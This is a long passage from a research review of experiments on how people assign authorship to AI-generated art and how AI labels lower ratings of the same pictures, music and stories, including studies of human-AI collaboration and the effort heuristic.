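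In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024) held an AI art competition with 432 Americans. Participants rated how far they agreed that various parties were authors of an image, on a scale from −3 to 3. They slightly agreed that the person who prompted the image (0.51) and the artists whose work trained the model (0.58) were authors. They were neutral about the model itself (0.03) and disagreed that the company that built it was an author (−0.48).

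Artists whose work was used for training scored high, whereas the people who supplied the source images came last in the 2020 experiments. Lima and colleagues asked about authorship, while Epstein and colleagues asked about responsibility for a sale or a fine. Lima and colleagues had also explained that such models learn from human work, which they concede may have made the artists more prominent.

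Users in the competition scored their own images nearly two points higher out of ten than other people did, yet their competitors were more inclined than they were to call them authors. Lima and colleagues suggest that users wanted to avoid liability, but did not test this. Users may also have noticed how little they had done, since half generated at most two images.

Professional artists may not divide credit into shares at all. Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece*, interviewed two digital artists with 22 years' experience each, who both said that whoever proposes the concept is the author. One had made a work in which visitors could destroy a violin, and did not regard the visitors as its authors. The researchers then showed artists a mock program that divides ownership by percentage, giving an artist 45%, for example, for writing a prompt and refining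 the result. They concluded that such figures don't fit how artists understand intention and agency. Two interviews are weak evidence for what artists in general believe. Treating whoever proposes the concept as the author would also give the patron of a portrait a stronger claim than most painters would accept.

### When a person reworks an AI image

Kamper and colleagues asked whether people get less credit for changing a picture if AI generated the original. The changed versions, attributed to a fictional artist named Alex, were either identical to the original, slightly different in color and contrast, or heavily reworked by the researchers in Photoshop. In the first study, 235 students rated from 1 to 5 how much new expression or meaning each version added, how far it changed the "essence" of the original, and how much creativity went into it.

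Ratings of creativity averaged 1.12 for unchanged versions, 1.82 for slightly changed ones and 3.49 for heavily changed ones. The degree of modification explained 76% to 81% of the variance in the three ratings, and 59% to 72% in a second study with 119 students. The source of the original image made almost no difference. In the first study, versions scored 2.20 for creativity when Alex had supposedly drawn the original and 2.08 when Alex had supposedly prompted an AI system to make it. The gap was statistically significant overall but not at any single level of modification. The second study found no reliable gap in creativity, though slightly changed versions scored a little higher on change of essence when the original was drawn than when it was AI-generated (2.17 against 1.95).

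More work on the original image did not help Alex either. Alex's versions scored 2.10 for creativity when the original had supposedly taken a hundred hours, and 2.19 when it had supposedly taken less than one.

The design partly explains why modification mattered so much. Every student saw both unchanged and heavily altered pictures and had to say how much had changed, but each read only one account of the source and so wasn't prompted to compare sources. The creativity gap in the first study also looks less trivial relative to the variation between students. If the groups were equal in size, the reported statistics imply an effect size of about 0.29. The studies give good evidence that people credit manual work on an AI image, but they can't rule out a small penalty for the AI source.

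The students rated how much Alex contributed creatively between one picture and the next, not how much they liked the result. They did not say who was the author of the finished picture. Kamper and colleagues nevertheless argue that copyright law should take more account of such human changes.

The samples limit how far the result generalizes. The students were about 20 years old on average, and more than 80% of those who completed the first study were women. Illustrators who compete with image generators might hold the AI source against Alex more than these students did. Kamper and colleagues propose testing artists and legal experts next.

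### Fact or framing

People seem to treat "tool" and "author" as summaries of who did what. When a description plainly states how much help a novelist had or how much of a poem was copied, their judgments follow it closely. Formosa's participants gave the author the same credit whether a given amount of help came from a person or an AI system. These results suggest that credit doesn't depend only on the words used for the machine.

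But the researchers told all these participants who had done what, and participants could believe a false account. Kamper's students rated work on images they were told Alex had drawn, although DALL-E had made them all. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023) found that the way researchers presented a collaboration largely determined whether people saw the human artist as its main creative agent.

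Wording therefore has the most influence when the audience can't check how a work was made. Someone who read only Christie's description of the Belamy portrait could not have known that Barrat's code was used to make it.

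## How an AI label changes the judgement of the same work

Information about who made a work can change how people judge it, as well as whom they credit for it. In most experiments that vary the label, people rate the same picture or piece of music lower when the label names an AI system as its maker. The drop tends to be small for liking and larger for meaning, and some recent experiments have not detected one.

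### An early experiment with pictures

*Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) used 30 pictures from Artbreeder, a website that produces art by machine learning. Half showed recognizable things and half were abstract. AI had made all of them, but the researchers randomly labelled about 15 "human-created" and the rest "AI-created", with a new assignment for each participant.

In the first study, 149 people recruited through Mechanical Turk rated each picture from 1 to 5 on how much they liked it, how beautiful it was, how profound or meaningful it was, and how much money it would be worth. Pictures labeled as human work scored higher on all four, with effect sizes of 0.17 for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for worth. Dividing by the spread of within-person differences instead would give 0.22, 0.29, 0.63 and 0.82.

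The estimates of worth don't measure willingness to pay. Someone who likes an AI picture as much as any other may still expect it to sell for less.

A second study repeated the experiment with 148 people from Prolific, another website that recruits paid participants, and found the same pattern. On the five-point scales, the human label raised ratings by about 0.24 points for liking, 0.23 for beauty, 0.37 for profundity and 0.52 for worth. It also raised ratings on five measures added in this study: how much emotion a picture stirred, how easily participants could imagine a story in it, how much it meant to them personally, how much effort it had taken and how much time it had taken.

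Bellaiche and colleagues then looked at how ratings of story and effort related to liking under each label. With the other ratings held constant, an extra point for effort went with 0.23 points more liking under the "human" label and 0.11 under the "AI" label. For story, the link was stronger under the AI label, at 0.23 points compared with 0.14 under the human label. When participants gave two pictures the same scores for emotion, story, personal meaning and effort, they usually liked the AI-labeled one slightly more, except at the top of the effort scale.

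The AI label itself lowers the scores for story and effort, so an AI-labeled picture probably has to be better to earn the same scores as a human-labeled one. The two pictures are then not comparable, so comparing them doesn't show that the label helps AI pictures once people see a story in them. Bellaiche and colleagues also suggest that people may treat effort as a sign of quality only in human work, but their figures show that the link also exists for AI work, though it is weaker.

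### What the pooled experiments show

de Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined such experiments in a meta-analysis, which pools the effect sizes of many studies to estimate an average. It covers experiments on visual art published between January 2017 and September 2024, and sorts their measurements into three groups.

| Kind of judgment | Examples | Studies | Effect sizes | Average effect of the AI label |
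|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual features | Color, shape | 6 | 16 | Small drop |
| Meaning and skill | Profundity, creativity | 26 | 49 | Moderate drop |
| Emotion and liking | Beauty, awe, liking | 27 | 94 | Small drop |

All three averages are statistically significant. The abstract describes their sizes in words, and by the usual convention "small" means about 0.2 and "moderate" about 0.5. That would put them close to Bellaiche's results for liking, beauty and profundity. Bellaiche's experiments fall within the period and are probably part of the pool, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. *Defending humankind* reports four other experiments, with 1,708 people, in which participants also liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as AI-made.

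The three averages in the table are based on a total of 159 effect sizes, but Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that de Rooij extracted 191. Both figures could be right if de Rooij left 32 out of the averages, perhaps because they were outliers or fit none of the groups, but neither the abstract nor Dolan explains the difference.

The finding on visual features has attracted the most attention but has the least evidence, with only six studies. It is also based on ratings, and a person who dislikes the idea of AI art may rate a picture's colors lower, along with everything else, without seeing them any differently.

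Results varied between studies by more than chance would explain, even after de Rooij allowed for several differences between them. De Rooij concludes that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people respond to art. The average is therefore a poor guide to how the audience at a particular exhibition will react to the pictures.

Setting explains part of the variation. According to Dolan, online experiments produced stronger evidence of bias than those in laboratories or galleries. Online participants see little besides the picture and the statement about its maker, while gallery visitors have much more to respond to. De Rooij has funding to test the bias in more realistic settings such as museums, with first results expected in late 2026.

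The source of the images and the style of the art also made a difference. Pictures of recognizable things showed a smaller drop in meaning than abstract ones, but a larger drop in emotional response. Bellaiche's first study conflicts with the finding on meaning, since the label affected both liking and profundity more when a picture was representational. Bellaiche's second study found no such difference, so the role of style is unsettled.

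### Are younger people less affected?

In the pooled results, older participants showed a stronger bias, which de Rooij takes as a sign of a generational shift. But Bellaiche and colleagues found no relationship between age and the size of the gap on any of their four questions, in either study.

These studies may have had too few participants to show an effect of age. With 149 people, a study can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.23 or more. The pooled result has a different weakness if, as is common, the analysis compared the average ages of whole samples. Young samples often consist of students, and older ones of people recruited online, as in Bellaiche's first study, where the average age was about 42. If student samples were also more often tested in laboratories, where the bias is weaker, some of the apparent effect of age could come from the setting.

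Even a real age difference would not establish a generational shift. Today's 25-year-olds may become more critical of AI art as they get older, or today's 60-year-olds may always have been more critical. Researchers would need to repeat the same experiment over many years to distinguish between these explanations.

### Music

Experiments on music have given less consistent results. In 2023, Shank and colleagues found that people liked human-sounding classical excerpts less when they believed an AI system had composed them, but the label did not consistently lower liking for electronic music. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* suggests that the label does more harm when it conflicts with what listeners expect of a genre.

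Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, found no such dependence on genre. They used 76 instrumental tracks in 15 styles, from swing to dubstep, all made by the music generators Suno and Stable Audio. One group of the 178 participants read that AI had composed the music, and another read that it came from film soundtracks. The tracks averaged 2.88 out of 5 for liking under the AI label and 3.18 under the soundtrack label. But with only about five tracks per style, the experiment could have missed differences between genres. The generator mattered more than the label, since Suno's tracks scored about 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

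After Stammer and colleagues adjusted for listeners' personalities, musical habits and attitudes to AI, the gap between the labels shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that attitudes to AI largely drove the effect. That conclusion is doubtful because they assigned the labels at random and the groups did not differ noticeably in their traits. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from no effect to a gap of 0.43 points. Listeners also answered the questions about AI after hearing the music, so the label may have influenced their answers.

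Labels can affect what listeners imagine as well as what they like. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played 300 American adults eight short piano pieces, four by Mozart, Ravel, Beethoven and Ketelbey and four generated by the program AIVA. Each piece was labeled "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI". On average, listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labeled as human and 50% of those labeled as AI. They also rated the stories less engaging when the piece was labeled as AI, at 3.23 out of 6 against 3.42, an effect size of about 0.17. Who had actually composed the piece made no detectable difference.

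*Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest null result. In the study, 400 people in the United States and Britain listened to three songs with Norwegian lyrics. One group read that the songs were by human musicians, and the other read that they were by AI models. The two groups did not differ in how much they liked the songs, how moved they felt, or how beautiful or creative they found the music.

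These participants had taken in at least some of what they read. Each description also mentioned good, bad or neutral behavior by the musician or model, and songs paired with bad behavior scored lower on every measure. But the moral information may have distracted people from who made the song. The researchers had also planned the experiment to detect an effect size of about 0.3, so it could easily have missed one as small as Wu and Holmes found.

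### Does the gap come from seeing both labels?

Bellaiche's participants saw both labels and had to state after every picture whether a human or an AI had created it. *Where does the bias begin?* describes an even more direct contrast, in which people viewed paintings in pairs, one labeled as human work and the other as AI work. Participants in such an experiment can easily guess what is being tested. They may also judge human and AI work against each other, which they might not do when looking at a single picture.

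Some support for this worry comes from outside the arts. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, attributed to either a person or an AI system. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. However, the study measured trust in hosts, which is quite different from liking a picture.

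A better test gives each participant only one label. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) did this with 470 Americans in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*. People who read that AI had made the art appreciated it less than people who read that a human artist had, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing both labels. However, the AI introduction described generative AI, while the human one gave an invented artist a name, a birth year and a degree from Dartmouth College. The artist's biography may have added appeal of its own.

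*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) also used separate groups but found no reliable difference. Its 254 participants each read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One group saw the story credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", another saw it credited to "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", and a third saw no author line. Across ratings of creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories averaged 4.72 out of 7 when credited to the human author and 4.52 when credited to the AI.

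That gap is an effect size of about 0.14, close to the 0.17 that Bellaiche found for liking. With around 80 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 or more, so its result is consistent with either a small drop or no drop. Todasco and Cesare read it the same way and conclude that any penalty for short fiction is probably small.

Readers also differed in ways the average does not show. People with less favorable views of AI were more willing to recommend a story by J. Taylor than the same story by Claude, while people with the most favorable views showed no such preference. Bellaiche and colleagues found a similar but slight pattern for profundity and worth. Readers in both groups also tended to enjoy a story more when they thought it had taken longer to write. This held even for the stories labeled as Claude's, which is further evidence against the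 idea that effort counts only in human work.

Seeing both labels side by side may well widen the gap, but these experiments do not show by how much, because they also differ in the works, the questions and the wording of the labels. Measuring the effect would take one experiment in which some people see both labels, others see only one, and everyone judges the same works.

### Is human work marked up or AI work marked down?

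A gap between the two labels can arise because people penalize AI work or because they give human work a bonus. Separating the two requires a group that judges the same work without a label. Bellaiche's experiments had no such group, since every picture had a label, and Malecki's third group saw no art. The pooled averages cannot separate them either, because some of the studies compared AI-labeled art with human-labeled art and others compared it with unlabeled art.

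Two more experiments included such a group. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite the story in 30 of these styles and asked 556 people whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's better matched each style. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025) played 152 people two calming and two upbeat tracks in September 2024. One track of each pair came from Suno and the other from a human producer. Both experiments gave some people correct labels, some reversed labels, and others none.

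The table shows how AI-made work fared under each label.

| Experiment and measure | Labeled as human work | No label | Labeled as AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todasco and Cesare: stories, rating out of 7 | 4.72 | 4.37 | 4.52 |
| Stammer and colleagues: music, liking out of 5 | 3.18 | 2.87 | 2.88 |
| Haverals and Martin: share choosing the AI text | 61.5% | 55.3% | 47.8% |
| Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri: share preferring the AI track, calming | 72% | 69% | 41% |
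| Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri: share preferring the AI track, upbeat | 50% | 39% | 37% |

The experiments on stories and music ratings suggest that people favour human work rather than penalise AI work, since the AI label did no worse than no label, but neither gives strong evidence. The differences between the story groups were not statistically significant, and a named author may make any story more appealing. Stammer's "human" label mentioned film soundtracks, which can raise expectations regardless of who composed the music.

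In Haverals and Martin's experiment, the unlabeled result falls roughly halfway between the two labeled results. But participants had to choose one of two texts, so even with an unlabeled group, we can't tell whether they marked GPT-4's version down or marked Queneau's up. The human label also named Queneau, a famous writer, which may have added to the effect. When 13 language models were given the same choices, the labels shifted their judgements much more than those of the human participants. The models chose GPT-4's version 64.1% of the time when it was labeled as human work and 29.8% when it was labeled as AI work.

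A further difficulty is that people without a label form their own beliefs about who made the music. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri asked their unlabeled group to guess which tracks were human. For the calming pair, 76.5% took Suno's track for human work and, unsurprisingly, the group's preferences resembled those of people given reversed labels. For the upbeat pair, 56.9% guessed correctly, and the group's preferences were closer to those of people given correct labels. Stammer's unlabeled group also knew that some of the music might be AI-generated, so its ratings may already have included a penalty.

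In this experiment, the labels changed which track people preferred but had no significant effect on which one they thought better conveyed calm or energy. People in all three groups chose the human tracks more often on that question.

There is some evidence of a bonus for human work, but not enough to rule out a penalty for AI work. A clean test would ask people to rate a single work without mentioning AI to the unlabeled group. It would also need about 700 participants per group to reliably detect an effect size of 0.15. The distinction matters to anyone selling AI-generated work, because a seller who admits to using AI loses little compared with one who says nothing if people only mark up human work, but loses more if they mark AI work down.

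### AI presented as a lone artist

De Rooij objects that many of the pooled studies present AI as an independent artist, whereas in practice "AI is typically used as a responsive material". De Rooij thinks this framing raises fears of machines replacing artists, so the studies may provoke a stronger reaction than real works would.

The labels in the newer experiments also omit any person who wrote prompts, chose among results or edited them. Todasco and Cesare named Claude as the author, Wu and Holmes listed "AI" as the composer, and Fleckenstein and colleagues described AI models that behaved well or badly. "AI-created" could describe Jason Allen's picture or one that a system produced without direction, so participants have to guess how much a person contributed.

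It is less clear that presenting AI as the creator produces the bias. Todasco's and Fleckenstein's experiments presented AI as an author or musician and still found no reliable drop in ratings. Conversely, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found in 2023 that a bias persisted even when the AI system had only helped a human artist. Wu and Holmes tried longer accounts of how an AI system had generated a piece. The effects resembled those of the short labels but were mostly not significant, and the studies were too small to be conclusive.

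Short labels also match some of what the public encounters. In 2025 the Velvet Sundown, a band whose songs, cover art and social media presence all came from AI, had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify. From its profile, which described it as a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction", listeners could learn that people were involved but not what they did. De Rooij's objection is stronger for a painter who trains a model on her own sketches and reworks the results by hand. An experiment that labels her paintings "AI-created" measures how people react to a description that leaves out most of her work.

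## Work made by a person with AI help

Two studies that compared human-AI collaborations with both human-only and AI-only work disagree on whether audiences mind AI less when a person shares in the work. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) found that readers marked a story down about as much when they were told a person had written it with AI as when they were told AI had written it alone. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found that people valued a painting by an artist and an AI program less than one by a human alone, but more than one by AI alone. These results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers studying collaboration differ in what they tell participants about the AI's part and in what they compare the work with.

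### Sixteen experiments with stories and poems

Between March 2023 and June 2024, Raj and colleagues ran 16 online experiments with a total of 27,491 people in the United States. They preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before they collected data. Each participant read one poem or piece of prose, and the researchers told most of them that the author was either a person or an AI model. ChatGPT had written the texts in all but one of the experiments. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. At that rate, a text that scored 5 out of 7 as human work would score about 4.7 as AI work. The human label usually described the author only as "a participant in a prior study", so a famous name or an impressive biography can't explain the gap.

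Most of the experiments also looked for conditions that would shrink the drop. The study's *Online Appendix* describes what the researchers varied:

- The text itself: poetry or prose, first or third person, positive, negative or neutral emotion, and human, animal, alien or robot characters.
- The task: some readers judged the text's artistry, others its objective quality and coherence.
- Readers' beliefs about AI: some first read an article about its impressive emotional or cognitive abilities.
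- The description of the AI: some readers got factual information about it, while others "met" an AI with a name, a gender and sometimes a picture.

Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty for the AI label. In one experiment, the label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less when the characters were aliens. The next experiment did not confirm this, and found that the label lowered ratings of creativity and quality more when the characters were animals. Humanizing the AI increased the penalty in one experiment, but two attempts to repeat that result failed. With so many combinations tested, chance alone would produce a few such findings. Raj and colleagues also checked whether the label gave readers mixed feelings, and found that it only made the text less appealing. In the one experiment that offered a real choice, the label had no detectable effect on whether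 people gave up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample.

The team first reported, in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), that disclosing AI use lowered ratings of emotional poems but had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories. They withdrew that paper in June 2024. Most of the 16 later experiments used prose, and the penalty appeared there too.

### Written with AI or written by AI

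Four of the experiments included a collaboration between a person and AI. In the first, which had 1,799 participants, some people read that a person had written the text and others that an advanced AI model had. Another group read descriptions of AI as a tool, which said either that an AI tool had written the text or that a participant had used AI as a tool to write it.

The word "tool" narrowed the gap between the "AI" and "human" versions because the human version lost its advantage. Participants rated the text much lower when they read that the person had used AI, and the two tool descriptions did not differ reliably. A second experiment, with 856 people, led to the same conclusion.

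The other two experiments used three simple labels, describing the author as a participant in a prior study, an AI model, or a participant using an AI model. In one, 665 people read ChatGPT's prose, and the collaboration label lowered its appeal slightly more than the AI label did, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In the last experiment, 1,572 people each read one of five stories that had won the Writer's Digest short story competition between 2018 and 2022. The AI label lowered appeal by 0.393 points and the collaboration label by 0.390. These stories were presumably written by people alone, so the penalty doesn't depend on ChatGPT's prose being weak.

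The reported statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points on the difference between the two figures, so the true penalty for the collaboration label could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the penalty for the AI label. But none of the other three experiments found a reliable advantage for collaboration either. If readers do treat the two labels differently when the wording is this brief, the difference is probably small.

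A famous name may not protect a creator from being judged more harshly for working with AI. FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* describes an experiment in which everyone heard the same short piece of video game music. Some participants read that the film composer Hans Zimmer wrote it, and others that a first-year music student did. Some in each group also read that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology". This lowered opinions of the composer even when he was Zimmer. The researchers measured the composer's perceived reputation and competence, so the result concerns the creator more than the music.

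Raj and colleagues measured perceived authenticity in eight of their experiments, including three of the four on collaboration. AI involvement lowered it in all eight. When they held perceived authenticity constant, AI's effect on ratings was no longer significant, except in one experiment, where a smaller drop in creativity ratings remained. In the experiment with 665 people, perceived authenticity accounted for the AI and collaboration penalties better than any other measure. A feeling that AI threatened human identity explained none of the penalty in the two experiments that tested it.

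Readers may find a story less sincere if AI had any part in it. Perceived authenticity mediated the link between AI involvement and lower ratings, but this doesn't prove that a loss of authenticity caused them. In several experiments, other beliefs also accounted for the lower ratings, such as how well readers thought the author understood human feelings.

### Paintings by an artist and a program

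Horton and colleagues studied collaboration in the last of six experiments, with 527 people chosen to represent the US population. Each participant saw two paintings. The first was labeled as made by either a human or an AI, and the second was always credited to "the artist Avery Taylor, collaborating with an artificial intelligence program" that could imagine and paint by itself.

Participants rated the collaborative painting 0.58 points lower for creativity than the human painting and 0.46 points higher than the AI painting. They valued it at about $127 less than the human painting but only $30 more than the AI painting.

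The first painting also affected how much credit people gave the artist. Those who had just seen an AI painting credited Taylor with 54% of the work on the collaboration, compared with 37% among those who had just seen a human painting (effect size 0.71). Horton and colleagues suggest that artists who use AI should encourage comparisons with work that AI made alone.

No participant saw the collaboration by itself. In two of the earlier experiments, people rated the same human-labeled painting as more creative after an AI-labeled painting than after another human-labeled one (4.85 vs. 4.62 and 5.14 vs. 4.95). If seeing an AI-labeled painting raises a collaboration's rating by a similar amount, that would explain a little under half of its 0.46-point lead over the AI painting.

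Horton and colleagues wanted to study artists who combine their own skills with a program's. They excluded merely choosing a prompt, which they compare to commissioning a painting. But they did not explain on the label what Taylor had contributed, so participants had to guess.

### Which part of the work the AI does

*Unlimited Editions* (2025) points out that studies of collaboration have typically treated all types and stages of help as a single condition. Messer (2024), in *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence*, separated two stages, the idea and the layout. In the first of three experiments, 278 people saw the same landscape and read that an artist had painted it in oil on canvas. The descriptions varied in whether the artist had thought of the idea alone or brainstormed with a chatbot, and whether the artist had designed the layout alone or arranged it from compositions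 that an AI tool suggested. The table shows the average ratings. Admiration was rated on a shorter scale than the other two measures.

| Idea | Layout | Liking, out of 10 | Seen as art, out of 10 | Admiration for the artist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | Artist | 7.90 | 8.25 | 4.96 |
| With AI | Artist | 7.40 | 7.96 | 4.19 |
| Artist | With AI | 6.35 | 5.90 | 3.66 |
| With AI | With AI | 7.01 | 6.66 | 3.60 |

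When the idea was the artist's own, AI help with the layout lowered people's liking for the painting, with an effect size of about 0.72. Messer concludes that brainstorming with AI does not harm the painting, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the artist did the rest, AI help with the idea was associated with a drop in liking of about 0.27, similar to the usual penalty for an AI-made picture. With around 70 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. People also admired the artist somewhat less for using the chatbot.

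People found the painting with AI help at both stages the least authentic of the four, but they liked it slightly more than the one with AI help on the layout alone. The difference in liking could be chance, but it is a reason to doubt that authenticity alone decides how much people like a picture. Messer found that AI involvement also made the painting seem more novel, which partly offset the loss of authenticity. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes a similar trade-off in another study, where a larger role for AI made collaborations seem less deep and less attractive but more original.

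Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, compared two kinds of help with writing. They first collected 407 short essays and stories from people who had worked in one of three ways:

- alone;
- with ChatGPT editing and polishing their own draft;
- with ChatGPT writing the first draft, which they then revised, mostly by prompting it again.

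The editing is close to the first of the five levels of involvement, and the drafting falls between the third and fourth. Another 786 people then rated six texts each, from one to five stars. About half of them learned how the writers had used AI. This information was accurate, unlike in most label experiments.

Participants rated both essays and stories lower when they learned that ChatGPT had written the draft. When they learned that it had only edited the text, they rated stories lower, but not reliably essays. Learning that the writer had used no AI made no significant difference. These results seem to show a penalty for AI and no bonus for human work, but participants who were told nothing about AI use knew that crowd workers had submitted the texts, so they may have assumed that people wrote all of them unaided.

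The difference between drafting and editing is clearest for essays. Among raters who were confident in their own writing, learning that AI had helped draft a story lowered its rating by 0.26 stars, and learning that AI had helped edit it lowered the rating by 0.18, but the margins of error overlap widely. Li's results therefore leave open whether limited help lowers ratings much less than extensive help for stories, which are closest to what Raj's participants read.

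Raters less familiar with ChatGPT accounted for most of the drop in ratings for AI drafts, while those who knew it well marked down the stories edited with AI. Raj and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this sort. In Li's experiment, disclosure also sometimes made people disagree more about the same text, including essays that ChatGPT had drafted. When writers disclose that they used AI, the ratings they receive may therefore depend more on who reads the work.

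A writer whose rating drops after disclosing AI help isn't necessarily rated below someone who avoided AI. The texts ChatGPT drafted scored higher than the unaided ones before disclosure and could keep a lead afterward. The writers chose how to work, so the lead may partly reflect who chose to use AI. The model was also GPT-3.5, which is far behind the systems writers use in 2026.

### Describing what the artist did

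Tim Döring and colleagues studied why people find some AI-assisted artworks more meaningful than others. TUM School of Management's *What Makes Human–AI Art Meaningful?* (2026) summarizes their four experiments, which had more than 900 participants in total. People found a work more meaningful and more valuable when the artist had guided the AI with elaborate prompts, when the artist rather than the AI had made the final refinements, or when they could see that the artist had picked the work from several AI outputs. Whether the artist prompted with text or images made no consistent difference.

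If his account is right, Jason Allen did all of this when he made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial". Döring's results suggest that viewers would value the picture more if they knew this than if they read only that it was made "via Midjourney".

ESCP's *In the age of AI, what makes art meaningful?* (2026) also concludes from the same research that a work's meaning depends less on who starts it than on who finishes it. But in Messer's first experiment, people liked a painting less when AI had helped with the layout, even though the artist painted every version by hand in oils.

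Messer's second experiment resembles the case of a painter who trains a model on her own sketches. It had 116 participants in three groups. The first group read about an artist who prompts a commercial image generator, chooses a picture and paints it on canvas. The second read that the artist had also trained the AI on a selection of his own images. The third also read that he did this to combine a human view of nature with a machine's.

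Perceived authenticity averaged 3.00 in the first group, 3.81 in the second and 4.32 in the third. The third group also rated the paintings as more like art than the first group did (7.97 versus 5.85 out of 10). The groups did not differ reliably in how much they liked the paintings. With fewer than 40 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in liking, but the result fits the general pattern for AI labels, which affect meaning more than liking.

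The effect of AI help also depended on the artist's stated purpose. In Messer's third experiment, 159 people read that an artist had made a set of paintings either to express inner feelings or to sell as stock images, and had either controlled the whole process or had help from AI. AI help lowered the paintings' score for deserving recognition from 4.09 to 2.83 when the aim was expression, but only from 2.97 to 2.82 when it was profit, where scores were low even without AI. Raj and colleagues had found no such difference when they asked readers to judge a text's coherence rather than its artistry, but they varied the reader's task, not the author's motive.

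### Why the results differ

| Study | Works | What people learned about the AI's part | Compared with | Result for collaborations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Prose | A person used an AI model | Human alone and AI alone, in separate groups | About as low as AI alone |
| Horton and colleagues | Paintings | An artist collaborated with a program | Human alone or AI alone, seen just before | Between the two |
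| Messer, first experiment | A painting | The stage at which AI helped | Human alone, in separate groups | Lower, mainly when AI helped with the layout |
| Li and colleagues | Essays and stories | Whether AI edited or drafted the text | The same text without this information | Lower for drafting, and for edited stories |
| Döring and colleagues | Visual art | How the artist prompted, selected and finished | Other AI-assisted works | Higher when the artist's part was visible |

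The medium is the most obvious explanation for the conflict between Raj and Horton, but its effect is unknown because none of these experiments used the same labels for both pictures and writing. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, notes that the bias could take a different form in visual art or music. It can't simply be that audiences forgive AI help in pictures and not in writing, because Messer found a large penalty for some AI-assisted pictures and Li found no reliable penalty for AI-edited essays.

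Whether participants could compare labels probably explains more. Horton's participants saw a collaboration right after a work with another label, whereas Raj's read one text with one label. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which studied written comments and not art, found that people preferred a human source, followed by a human helped by AI, AI helped by a human, and AI alone. People can evidently rank degrees of AI involvement, but someone who sees only one label has little reason to think about the others.

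However, Messer's and Li's participants each read about only one way of using AI, and their ratings still varied with the kind of help, even without a direct comparison. The descriptions they read stated what the AI had done, whereas Raj's collaboration label could apply to an author who had a chatbot check the spelling or to one who typed a single line and kept the result. The second case is much the same process as the one the AI label describes, since an AI model normally writes a story because somebody asks for one. If most readers imagined that process under both labels, matching penalties would make sense. This is the most plausible explanation for Raj's result, but it is untested. If it is correct, we could infer little from the result about how readers would judge a novelist known to have used AI only for research.

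Döring's results don't conflict with Raj's, because Döring's compare AI-assisted works with one another. A picture with a full account of the artist's part can be rated above other AI-assisted pictures and still below the same picture with no AI involved. In Messer's experiments, the paintings by the artist with a self-trained model and a stated purpose scored 7.97 for being art, close to the 8.25 for the all-human painting in the first experiment. But the paintings and participants were different, so the two scores can't show whether a good explanation fully makes up for the drop in ratings caused by the word "AI".

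## Why the label matters to audiences

Someone who sees an AI label beside a picture may conclude that it took little work to make, that no artist touched it, that nobody felt anything while making it, or that machines are taking over something only people could do. Psychologists have used each of these conclusions to explain the attribution effect. All four explanations could be partly right, but they imply different ways to shrink the effect.

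### Effort as a sign of quality

Most people find it hard to judge a poem or an abstract painting, so they may take the work that went into it as a clue to its quality. Justin Kruger and colleagues called this the effort heuristic in 2004. In one experiment, people rated a poem higher when they read that the poet had spent 18 hours on it rather than 4. In another, people compared two paintings and tended to favor whichever had supposedly taken longer. Image generators work in seconds, so an AI label could lower ratings by suggesting a picture took almost no effort. In a US sample of 709 people, Horton and colleagues found that the label did make a painting seem quicker to produce.

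The effort heuristic is less well established than its fame suggests. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, a record of replications, lists a 2023 attempt by Ziano and colleagues that confirmed the result for paintings. They did not find the result for the poem in their first attempt, and a second gave mixed results. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) led some people to think that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent, which changed what they inferred from the same information about effort. A viewer who thinks good art takes talent has less reason to judge a painter harshly for working quickly.

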